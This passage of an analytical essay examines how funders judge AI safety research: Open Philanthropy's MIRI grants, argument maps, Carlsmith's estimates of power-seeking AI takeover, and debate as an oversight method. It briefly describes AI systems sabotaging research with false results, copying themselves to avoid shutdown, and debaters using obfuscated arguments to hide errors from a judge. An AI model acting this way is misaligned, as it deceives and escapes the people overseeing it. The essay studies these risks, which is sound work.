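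Most of the other reasons concerned the people at MIRI. They had written in depth about the difficulty of giving an AI the right values since at least 2001, when very few others did. MIRI had also helped other researchers and organisations get started, it shared Open Philanthropy's values, and its approach to AI risk added variety to a small field. Open Philanthropy also hoped for better results from MIRI's new machine learning agenda, which it had not reviewed thoroughly. Part of the money compensated MIRI's staff for their time on the review. But Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's undiplomatic style had sometimes made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, and that its staff had little experience with machine learning.

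MIRI called the criticisms generally reasonable and said it either agreed with them or thought the disagreement would take a longer conversation to resolve. Soares traced the disagreement to two differences with the advisers. He was more pessimistic about making an AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more optimistic that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people built first. Neither difference concerns the five results, so even perfect reviews of them would not have resolved the main disagreement. He also attributed the length of the discussions to mathematical intuition about which problems are worth pursuing, and wrote that conveying the reasoning behind such intuitions "turns out to be really difficult".

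### One enthusiastic reviewer, then a committee

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years. By then it wanted to see impressive machine learning results, a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research's relevance, or some other new benefit. In 2017, after one year, it granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, which was close to the rate it had rejected in 2016. The grant covered about half of MIRI's expected budget and, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, depended on other donors providing the rest.

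The main reason was a very positive review of the logical induction paper by a machine learning researcher. The funder took the reviewer seriously because they were interested in AI safety and because at least one of its close advisers, as well as the machine learning community generally, considered them outstanding. It had not previously found anyone with similar qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It also worried less about appearing to endorse MIRI, because it had since made several other grants in the field.

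The reviewer judged the argument, but the funder relied on the reviewer's standing, so this was an appraisal of the kind on Goldman's list. Outsiders could check neither the reviewer's standing nor the reasoning, because Open Philanthropy didn't publish the name or the review. How much one enthusiastic reviewer should count also depends on how many people the funder had asked. If each of seven outstanding researchers has a 10% chance of being excited by work of no value, there is a 52% chance that at least one will be. The study of Danish grants found that domain experts were least accurate when they gave top scores, though the reviewer, a machine learning researcher, may not have been a domain expert in this kind of logic.

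In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2,652,500 over two years, including an increase that November. It still saw the pros and cons much as before, but a committee now set the amount. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes a small group of staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. They read and discussed material from the grantees, then each divided a fixed budget among those organisations, and Open Philanthropy averaged the results. This made the amount less dependent on one programme officer, but the members were comparing whole organisations, and the procedure did not require anyone to review MIRI's mathematics again.

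Open Philanthropy admitted that it was not vetting these grantees as thoroughly as it wanted to, and that individual donors sometimes believed its investigations went deeper than they did. A donor who took the 2019 grant as a new endorsement of the research would have made that mistake. The committee also set the next grant at $7.7 million over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that, with money left from 2019, this came to $4.38 million a year, almost nine times the 2016 grant.

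### How the judgements look now

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares writes that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had begun this research in 2017 and kept most of it private. It sought a workable basis for AI that didn't depend on the methods of deep learning, and was not the research Open Philanthropy had reviewed. Soares did not know whether it had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Work related to Agent Foundations continued, and a revised version of the paper on optimal predictors appeared in the *Journal of Applied Logics*. By the time of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI thought the whole alignment field was very unlikely to succeed in time, and gave policy and communication priority over research.

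None of this proves the reviewers right. In 2017, Dewey put the chance that MIRI's foundational work would be very helpful at around 10%. A funder of such work expects it to fail nine times out of ten, so one failure hardly counts against the decision to fund it, and this failure was in a different project. MIRI's leaders admitted the failure openly, which doesn't prove MIRI right either, but it is evidence of their honesty, which mattered to a funder relying so much on its opinion of them.

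The advisers' conditional claim about deep learning now looks more important. Ten of the 20 years have passed, and all the leading AI systems are built with deep learning. This makes the case in which the advisers expected MIRI's work to be least useful much more likely, and they were right to give it weight. It is harder to say whether they were also right that the work would not help in that case.

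Soares had agreed with them that people would probably not have a principled understanding of the first AI systems smarter than humans, but he thought this lack of understanding was what would make those systems dangerous. The success of deep learning does not settle that disagreement. It bears more on his other crux, since basic research has not yet redirected the field and MIRI's attempt to find a different foundation did not work.

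### Paying for a first stage

Open Philanthropy made a small grant first, then a larger one after a good review. Staged funding like this can make an agenda worth supporting even when the funder thinks the agenda will probably fail.

Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of being sound, costs 10 units and pays 60 if it is sound. Funding it outright is worth

0.1 × 60 − 10 = −4.

Now suppose the funder spends 1 unit first and the other 9 only if the agenda passes a review. Sound agendas pass 80% of the time and unsound ones 10%. Out of 100 such agendas, eight of the 10 sound ones and nine of the 90 unsound ones pass. The first stage costs 100 units, and completing the 17 agendas that pass costs another 153. The eight sound ones return 480, for a gain of 227, or about +2.3 per agenda. The funder loses two sound agendas but avoids paying in full for 81 unsound ones. An agenda that passes has a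 47% chance of being sound, up from 10% before the review.

The plan's value depends on how well the review separates sound agendas from unsound ones. If it cannot tell them apart, an agenda that passes still has only a 10% chance of being sound, so spending 9 more units brings an expected return of 6. The funder should then stop, and has wasted the first unit. A review can also be too strict. The evaluator who was 12 steps short had a 28% chance of following a sound argument to the end. If only 28% of sound agendas pass, while 10% of unsound ones still do, the plan is worth −0.4 units. At that rate of false passes, the review has to pass at least 36% of sound agendas for the plan to break even. The cost of the review must also be subtracted from the gain, and 100 hours of a programme officer's time plus a dozen reviewers is a lot to spend before a grant of $500,000.

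The first stage should also produce something that makes the review more accurate. MIRI already had its decisive result, logical induction, when it received the first grant, so the extra year mainly provided time to write it up and find someone able to judge it. That may have been worth the money, since the outside reviewers of 2016 had seen only the papers leading up to it. But by 2019 MIRI's largest research effort was the private work begun in 2017. The funder could learn little about whether that work was sound from the 2016 reviews or the enthusiastic 2017 one, and its secrecy made it hard for outsiders to review it before the next payment.

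## Argument maps and premises with probabilities

Open Philanthropy's advisers sometimes had to guess how MIRI expected a result to make AI safer. An argument map shows such connections in a diagram of a conclusion, the premises behind it and the objections to them. An evaluator can then see which claims an agenda depends on before deciding whether to believe them.

### How to draw an argument

Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018, *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*) taught students a style of argument map with the conclusion at the top and reasons branching out below it. Claims that support the conclusion only in combination share a bracket labelled "because", while a claim that supports it alone gets its own bracket. Objections follow the same rules, with brackets labelled "however". A dashed border marks a premise that the argument needs but the text never states.

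Soares's case for MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, much simplified, might look like this:

- Work on logical uncertainty is worth funding, because
  - it will be very hard to make a smarter-than-human AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and
  - a theory of logical uncertainty would provide part of that understanding (however, it may not apply to systems that developers build with deep learning), and
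  - basic research can change what kind of advanced AI people build first, and
  - the theory will be ready in time (unstated).

All four premises share a bracket, so the conclusion loses this support if any one of them fails. If they were separate reasons, a critic would have to refute all four. The papers that Open Philanthropy sent out for review bear only on the second premise, so a funder who drew this map beforehand would have seen that the reviews could settle little of the argument.

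Lawyers drew such diagrams long before there was software to draw them. In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, an American legal scholar, published a method for charting all the evidence in a trial, with different symbols for testimony and circumstantial evidence and lines from each item to the fact it supports. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a scheme for single arguments in 1958. In his example, the claim that Harry is a British subject rests on the fact that Harry was born in Bermuda. The general rule that people born in Bermuda are British subjects connects the two, and Toulmin called such a rule a warrant. The scheme also has places for the law behind the rule, a qualifier such as "presumably", and exceptions.

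Outsiders often lack the warrant, which is the rule that makes a fact matter to the argument. The listener who was unmoved when told that evolution is the simplest explanation had been given the fact but not the rule. Experts rarely state such rules because everyone they usually talk to accepts them.

### Safety cases

In aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to operate in a particular setting. AI researchers have begun to borrow the method. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the AI through debate, in which two AIs argue against each other before a judge who knows less than they do. The case that this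 makes the AI safe to use has four main claims:

1. The AI has become good at debating.
2. An AI that is good at debating under these rules is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The company uses it only where it can tolerate some errors.

The author splits each claim into subclaims. If the subclaims do not logically imply the claim, the author must add a side-claim explaining why they are enough, so Toulmin's warrant becomes compulsory. The author must also address defeaters, which are possible reasons the argument fails.

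Buhl and colleagues call the resulting argument "not strong with current techniques". They found it useful for planning research, and it became the basis of the alignment section of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. Laying out the argument this way is a good way to make an agenda clear, because every claim without enough evidence becomes a research question with a stated reason for asking it. If a team proposes to test whether winning debates correlates with honesty, a funder can see that the project addresses the second claim and that success would leave the other three unresolved.

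*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises such work for departing from the practice it borrows from. In established industries, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find hazards and reduce them. Alignment researchers have mostly written theirs to justify deploying a system that already exists. A developer that starts writing its safety case only when it wants to deploy has a motive to overlook defeaters. A funder could avoid part of this problem by asking for the argument map before the research begins.

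### Software that builds the map

Several tools make maps easier to produce. On Kialo, a public debating site, users add pros and cons beneath a claim, then pros and cons beneath those, and rate how much each one matters. Argdown is a text format in which the author types claims as an indented list, with a plus sign for support and a minus sign for attack. A program then draws the map.

A person can map an argument without being able to judge it. *Multi-level computational methods for interdisciplinary research in the HathiTrust Digital Library* describes a project in which a researcher who was not a domain expert extracted arguments from scholarly books by following rules that experts had written, helped by words such as "because" and "therefore". But no such words mark a premise that the author leaves out, and an outsider may not notice that it is missing.

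Language models can now do the same job. *AMTAIR*, a prototype for arguments about AI risk, has a model read a text and write down its claims and the links between them in Argdown. It then looks for the author's probabilities and builds a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives each claim a probability for every true-or-false combination of the claims that bear on it. A claim with three others bearing on it needs eight probabilities.

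Few authors supply so many probabilities, so the software has to fill the gaps. It assumes as little as possible, which means 50% for a yes-or-no claim with no other information. It also has to translate words into numbers. In the project's demonstration, a text says that people "usually" don't run the sprinkler when it rains, and the software turns this into a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on when it rains. Most people would probably use "usually" for something far less certain. An evaluator who sees only the finished network can't tell the author's opinions from the software's guesses. The prototype produces the structure before the probabilities, so a person can check each separately, but its accuracy has yet to be fully tested.

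One of its main examples is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter of the same work, the report suits formal treatment because it already has separate premises, clear dependencies between them and numerical probabilities. Most research agendas have none of these, so success with Carlsmith's report is weak evidence of how the software would handle them.

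### Six premises and an answer of 5%

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring power, such as science or strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for them. He broke the catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true. This allows multiplication:

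0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

Carlsmith was then working at Open Philanthropy, which later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to ask superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, about the same premises. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their results as of May 2023. The last column of the table shows how Carlsmith's answer would change if he raised the probability of only that row's premise by ten percentage points.

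| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's answer after a ten-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | 5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
| 3. It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 6.4% |
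| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 6.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.2% if multiplied | 12.7% if all six rise |

A ten-point rise matters most when a premise's probability is low, because going from 40% to 50% multiplies the answer by 1.25, while going from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125. Ten points is a small error for guesses of this kind, but making it in the same direction on all six of Carlsmith's premises could move the answer as low as 1.6% or as high as 12.7%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got answers from about 1% to about 40%, and he asked readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

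In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. All these figures are now out of date, because the report came out before ChatGPT and its premises are about a technology that has since changed a great deal. They still show what an evaluator gains from having the premises set out.

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a combined probability of 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. They thought it more likely than he did that people would be able and eager to build such systems and would find it hard to make them safe. Their overall estimate was lower than his because of the last three premises, which concern what happens next. Carlsmith gave these a combined probability of 25%, and the superforecasters gave them 0.5%. An evaluator with two hours should spend them on the fifth premise, where the estimates differ by a factor of eight, and can skip the question of whether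 the technology is feasible.

The map also helps the evaluator decide whom to ask. *Why They Disagree*, an analysis of podcast debates about AI risk, sorts premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Carlsmith's sixth premise is largely moral, since it depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be. He saw little reason to defer to forecasters on it, and a funder need not defer to computer scientists either.

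### Do more premises mean a lower answer?

Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. His example is a forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at 74%, and Trump went on to win.

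He named three errors. People estimate each stage's probability from how things look today, instead of assuming that all the earlier stages have already happened. They forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so every added stage lowers the final estimate.

A small model shows how much the first error can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong one passes each of six stages with probability 0.8 and a weak one with probability 0.2. Seen from the start, every stage has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 0.5^6, or 1.6%. But the true probability of passing all six is

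0.5 × 0.8^6 + 0.5 × 0.2^6 ≈ 0.13,

which is eight times as high. Each stage passed is evidence that the candidate is strong, so the correct probabilities climb from 50% for the first stage to 68% for the second and almost 80% for the last.

Soares raised the same objection to Carlsmith's argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2^n whatever the subject. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own quick estimates came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he took the difference as a sign that the number of steps affected his answers too.

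Carlsmith had anticipated the objection and included a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also gives about 5%. This is a weak check, because he had already settled on his views and tried to keep the two versions consistent. He also restated the argument as a case for survival, at 95%. This did not reassure Soares, because one false premise was still enough for survival. He suggested an argument in which survival has many requirements instead. If humanity needs 20 years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture, with probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, its chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might well survive without meeting all three requirements.

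He answered more generally that some claims do have many requirements. The probability that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny, and listing the parts helps people see why. In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that failing to break a claim into parts can hide how much it requires. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method on practical grounds. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work an especially bad example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that his probabilities were conditional, and that businesses routinely estimate each step of a purchase to predict how many people will complete it, with better results than a single guess.

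Kaufman is right that two examples can't show whether the method usually misleads, especially as nobody yet knows whether cryonics works. Multiplying the probabilities is valid when they are properly conditional, but an evaluator can't tell from the result whether the author imagined each stage properly. The superforecasters' answers suggest this may matter. Their stated probability for all six premises together was 1%, five times the product of their median probabilities for the individual premises. Medians from different people need not multiply to the group's joint estimate, so the gap doesn't prove bias, but it is large enough to ask about. Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether their product differed from their direct estimate, and any evaluator can ask an author the same question.

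Listing alternatives can also mislead, by making an outcome look too likely, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. If something can happen in six independent ways, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 47%. A critic can make a research agenda look hopeless by dividing its path to success into ten stages, and a supporter can make it look promising by naming ten ways it might be useful. An evaluator who receives only one of these lists should try to write the other.

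### Mapping a disagreement

While Carlsmith mapped one argument, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project tried to map the whole debate about catastrophic risk from AI. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes the resulting map, which builds on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and draws on a literature review and conversations with experts. The map contains disputed claims, possible disasters and the research agendas that might prevent them, with arrows showing which claims affect the probability of others. For example, whether advanced AI will act as an agent affects how likely it is to improve itself, which affects how suddenly its abilities might grow, which affects the risk of catastrophe.

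This design is attractive to a funder because it connects an agenda to the disputes its value depends on. Users could also replace an expert's probability with their own and see what changes. The team built the structure first and left most of the probabilities for later, and by the 2022 report the software could accept them. But the map is so large that it is split into modules, each with its own diagram, and a newcomer would need a guide to it. At the launch, only people with an expensive software licence could edit the full model.

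A shorter way to map a disagreement is to look for its cruxes, the claims on which a change of mind would also change one's conclusion. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. The worried group were domain experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in the effective altruism community. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. For eight weeks both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

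Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median worried participant put the chance of AI causing extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100 at 25% before the project and 20% after it. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The small fall among the worried was partly due to events outside the project. Three of the six who lowered their estimates credited the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

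The groups looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would make the sceptics worry more, and its absence would make the worried group worry less. Yet the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Near-term economic effects and many commonly discussed AI abilities were not strong cruxes. The worried group cared most about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power, so research that answers one side's questions may not change the other side's views.

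Missing background does not seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that less intelligent species have often died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting. A better map of such an argument won't persuade someone who doubts that this kind of argument can predict anything.

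*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), published in *Risk Analysis*, studied only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. People with no settled opinion might change their views more. Scientists who work with their opponents also seem to change their views more often, perhaps because they usually collect new data together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had worked this way. About 34% reported a change of belief on either side, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

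One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks this is mostly because people expect their peers to have good reasons. When an evaluator counts how many people in such a group hold a view, those who hold it because their peers do add little evidence.

### What the trials of mapping measured

The best evidence that mapping improves reasoning comes from Princeton University. Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues taught 105 first-year students to map arguments from philosophy papers in a 12-week seminar. These students and 56 others took the logical reasoning part of the US law school admission test at the start and end. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, while the others improved by 0.5, which could be chance. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations,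 a large effect for a course. In a separate comparison, a grader who did not know who wrote each essay scored 15 essays by seminar students 0.87 standard deviations higher than 44 from a large lecture course. In their essays, the seminar students showed a better understanding of the arguments and reported them more accurately.

The researchers could not assign students at random. Many of the comparison students had also wanted a place in the seminar, which makes the comparison fairer, but they received no other training in argument analysis. The seminar students had three instructors for every fifteen of them, detailed weekly feedback and more than five hours of exercises a week. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the gain came from the diagrams. Earlier studies, many without a comparison group, had reported similar gains on another critical thinking test.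 When later researchers gave students both tests, the effect on the law school questions was only a third as large as on the other test.

None of these studies measured whether a map helps an outsider judge a specialist argument correctly. The students learned to draw maps, whereas a funder would usually receive a finished one. The law school questions also contain all the information needed to answer them, whereas evaluators of a research agenda may lack background that its argument requires. Cullen and colleagues had begun laboratory experiments in which some people see a diagram and others a matching prose description, but the questions are again about an argument's structure.

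A more relevant trial would use arguments from a technical field in which the truth is now known, some sound and some with a false premise. All the outsiders would read the arguments as prose, and half would also get maps. Both groups would have the same time limit, and the researchers would count correct verdicts. A map might make people more accurate by directing them to the weak premise, or it might only make them more confident, because a tidy diagram is easier to follow than a long report. The trial has to include bad arguments to distinguish these effects, as does a test of any persuasive rewrite.

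### Short claims that take years to assess

The box for Carlsmith's third premise on the map has room only for the sentence and its 40% probability. To assess the premise, an evaluator needs to know how training shapes what a system pursues, how often tests would reveal a dangerous goal, and what companies will release under competitive pressure. Carlsmith discusses these matters at length, but still wrote that part of the premise was much harder to think about than the rest.

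Suppose that a map reduces the earlier 20-step argument to six premises, and that all 12 steps the evaluator is missing support the same premise. The evaluator can now judge the other five premises and knows which one to ask a domain expert about. To judge that premise themselves, they still need the full 24 hours of explanation.

Two people can also interpret the same box differently. Soares told Carlsmith that his own idea of which AI systems are worth worrying about did not quite match the report's definition. He said he would use his own, and warned that this might explain some of their apparent disagreement. If specialists who know each other's work can misunderstand each other this way, an outsider comparing their percentages could easily mistake a difference in meaning for a difference in belief.

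Some considerations affect the whole argument rather than a single premise. Carlsmith suspected that detailed pictures of the future tend to be wrong, and he knew that most of the people he discussed AI with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both throughout, but the individual premises don't show how. After reading the superforecasters' reviews, he thought that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration, rather than which considerations there were. A map can list the considerations, but weighing them takes judgement, which is the hardest kind of background to pass on.

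An evaluator can always ask the author to divide a difficult premise into smaller ones. Dividing every premise of a long argument would take too long, so somebody has to choose which premises to examine more closely. In debate, an opponent who wants to find the mistake makes that choice.

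## How debate lets a judge check one step of a long argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using debate to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, for example the one "who said the most useful true thing". Only one AI can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. After training, the AI can answer questions without a debate each time. A funder could also stage a single debate between human experts, much as the science court would have done.

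The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues give theoretical reasons to hope that it is, but they treat it as an empirical question for each kind of task.

### Following one branch

"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may change their mind after every statement, so the debate should end when one debater gives up because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels sure. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bob only had to show that Bali was better than her first answer.

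The full case for a destination would cover every consideration, every reply to it and every reply to those replies. The debate follows only one chain of replies, so the judge needs to know about passports but not about beaches or the weather in February. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

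When an argument is long because each step builds on the last, the debaters can narrow it down by repeated halving. Alice states what she has established by the midpoint, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They repeat this with that half until one step is left. Five rounds are enough for the earlier 20-step argument, and 20 rounds are enough for a million steps.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one AI, the author, writes a large change to a piece of software and another, the reviewer, checks it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, which calls a library (code that somebody else wrote), and claims that the library doesn't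 behave as the author assumes. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can look up the version number and know who is right without having read or understood the rest of the code.

### Cross-examination

The debaters can also find the disputed step in one move, by a method that computer scientists call cross-examination:

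1. Alice writes out the whole calculation, including the result of every step.
2. Bob either accepts it or points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. If it is wrong, Bob wins, and otherwise Alice does.

Suppose Alice adds up a million payments and writes down the running total after each one. If every line is correct, her final total is correct too, and Bob has no error to point to. So if her final total is wrong, at least one line must be wrong. Bob points to that line, and the judge checks it by adding one payment to the previous total.

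Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. They describe the calculation as a circuit of s logic gates, each of which takes in two bits and puts out one. A bit is a single 0 or 1. Bob needs log2(s) bits to write down the number of the gate he is challenging. The judge reads that number, then the three bits Alice wrote for the gate's two inputs and its output. The judge therefore never has to read more than

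log2(s) + 3

bits. A circuit of 2^20 gates, or about a million, needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits. A circuit twice as large needs one bit more, and a circuit of a billion gates needs 33.

The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads k bits one at a time, using each to decide where to look next, can reach only about 2^k different places in the input. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge needs about 20 reads to reach them all. Letting the judge choose places at random saves at most three reads.

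### What debate can settle

The main theorem in the same paper concerns a class of problems called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Trying every possible game would take longer than the age of the universe, but the computer would only have to store one game at a time. The "/poly" means that the computer may also use a crib sheet, whose length is limited in the same way as the memory. The same crib sheet must be used for every case of a given size.

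Irving and colleagues showed that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly and the judge does a moderate amount of calculation. A judge working alone can answer only questions that are easy to solve. With one expert's worked answer, as in a research proposal, the judge can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check. Adding an opponent who points out flaws lets the judge answer still more questions, as does each additional round of replies.

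Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the judge doesn't even have to do the moderate amount of calculation. PSPACE/poly consists of exactly the problems that a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size. To show that a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE/poly this way, they apply cross-examination to the judging itself. Alice writes out the calculation a diligent judge would do to check the whole debate, Bob points to an error in it, and the actual judge checks only that step. To show that every problem settled this way is in PSPACE/poly, they use the fact that a judge who reads so few bits can look in only a moderate number of places. The debaters can therefore leave out everything else, and the judge's instructions fit on the crib sheet.

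Researchers studying debate conclude that a judge needs only around 20 reads for a million bits of input, however complex the problem. But their formula gives up to 43 if a diligent judge would have to perform a trillion steps. That is still very few, which is why debate appeals to an evaluator with two hours for a review. If an opponent could always point to the one step that fails, the evaluator who was missing 12 steps would need two hours instead of 24.

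### Three assumptions about the steps

The 23 bits are enough only because the judge knows the rule for each step and can check a step without any other background, and because the opposing debater can find the error. Only parts of a strategic argument about a research agenda meet these conditions.

In a circuit, everyone knows which gate is where, and the rule for a gate is a table with four rows. Some parts of an agenda, such as a proof, a cost calculation or a statement about what an experiment found, have rules almost as clear. For example, two debaters could have used a short calculation to settle whether the standard forecasting method fails on the example in MIRI's paper. But there is no clear rule for checking MIRI's premise that basic research can change what kind of advanced AI people build first. Specialists disagree about what would count as support for it, so a judge may read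 the whole argument and still not know whether the step is valid.

The second condition fails when concepts build on each other. If the opponent challenges step 15 of the 20-step argument, and the evaluator can't understand it without the concepts introduced in steps 9 to 14, checking it takes 14 hours. The judge could easily settle the software dispute by looking up a fact, but many disputes about agendas end in a prediction. Irving and colleagues point out that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. The same problem arises when a funding decision depends on whether AI companies will adopt a safety method in five years' time, because the judge can't check that when the decision is made.

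The opponent may also fail to find the error. The theorem assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, but real experts and AIs don't. There may not even be a single error to find. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. The conclusion is then poorly supported even though every step looks reasonable, and Bob can't honestly call any of them wrong.

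Cross-examination also covers only the steps Alice has written down. That doesn't matter for a circuit, where nothing can be missing, but an agenda's main fault may be something it leaves out, such as a better use for the money. In the looser debate about holidays, Bob could bring up Bali himself. A debate about an agenda would also need to let Bob raise points that Alice left out, although the 23-bit guarantee doesn't cover debates that allow this.

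### When nobody can find the mistake

In December 2020, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes described the most serious known problem with debate, which is called an obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that neither side can tell which part is wrong, even when both know that one of them must be. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Barnes found that such arguments came up naturally when people tested debate, so a debater might well learn to use them without anyone intending it.

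In Barnes's example, a number x is the product of two very large primes chosen at random. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows, almost for certain, that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice nevertheless claims that x is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor of x. Bob has to say which of the ten claims is false. He knows that at least one is, but to tell which, he would have to find a factor. If he guesses, Alice divides the range he chose into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until a single number is left. The judge then checks whether that number divides x. If it doesn't, Alice wins. When x has about 600 digits, Bob's chance of guessing a factor is less than one in 10^290.

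The example works only if factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) explained in *Now It Can Be Told* that the result Anthropic was about to publish was a quantum algorithm for problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Papers Find Theoretical Weakness in Some Post-Quantum Systems* (2026) reports that the algorithm gives no way to break 2,048-bit RSA, a form of encryption that relies on the difficulty of factoring numbers of about 600 digits. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that AI agents had made it cheaper to factor the numbers behind older 1,024-bit keys, but that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. If somebody finds a fast way to factor on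 ordinary computers, Barnes's point will need a different example, but any problem will do if it is easy to know that a flaw exists and hard to find it.

A judge in the prime number debate could run the Miller–Rabin test, but evaluators of research agendas rarely have a quick test like that. They may hear from a critic who is sure that a 200-page argument goes wrong somewhere but can't say where. If they side with the author, they will accept obfuscated arguments, but if they side with the critic, anyone stubborn enough can defeat a sound agenda. Even a long argument made in good faith can contain a mistake that nobody can find.

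### Writing the whole argument out

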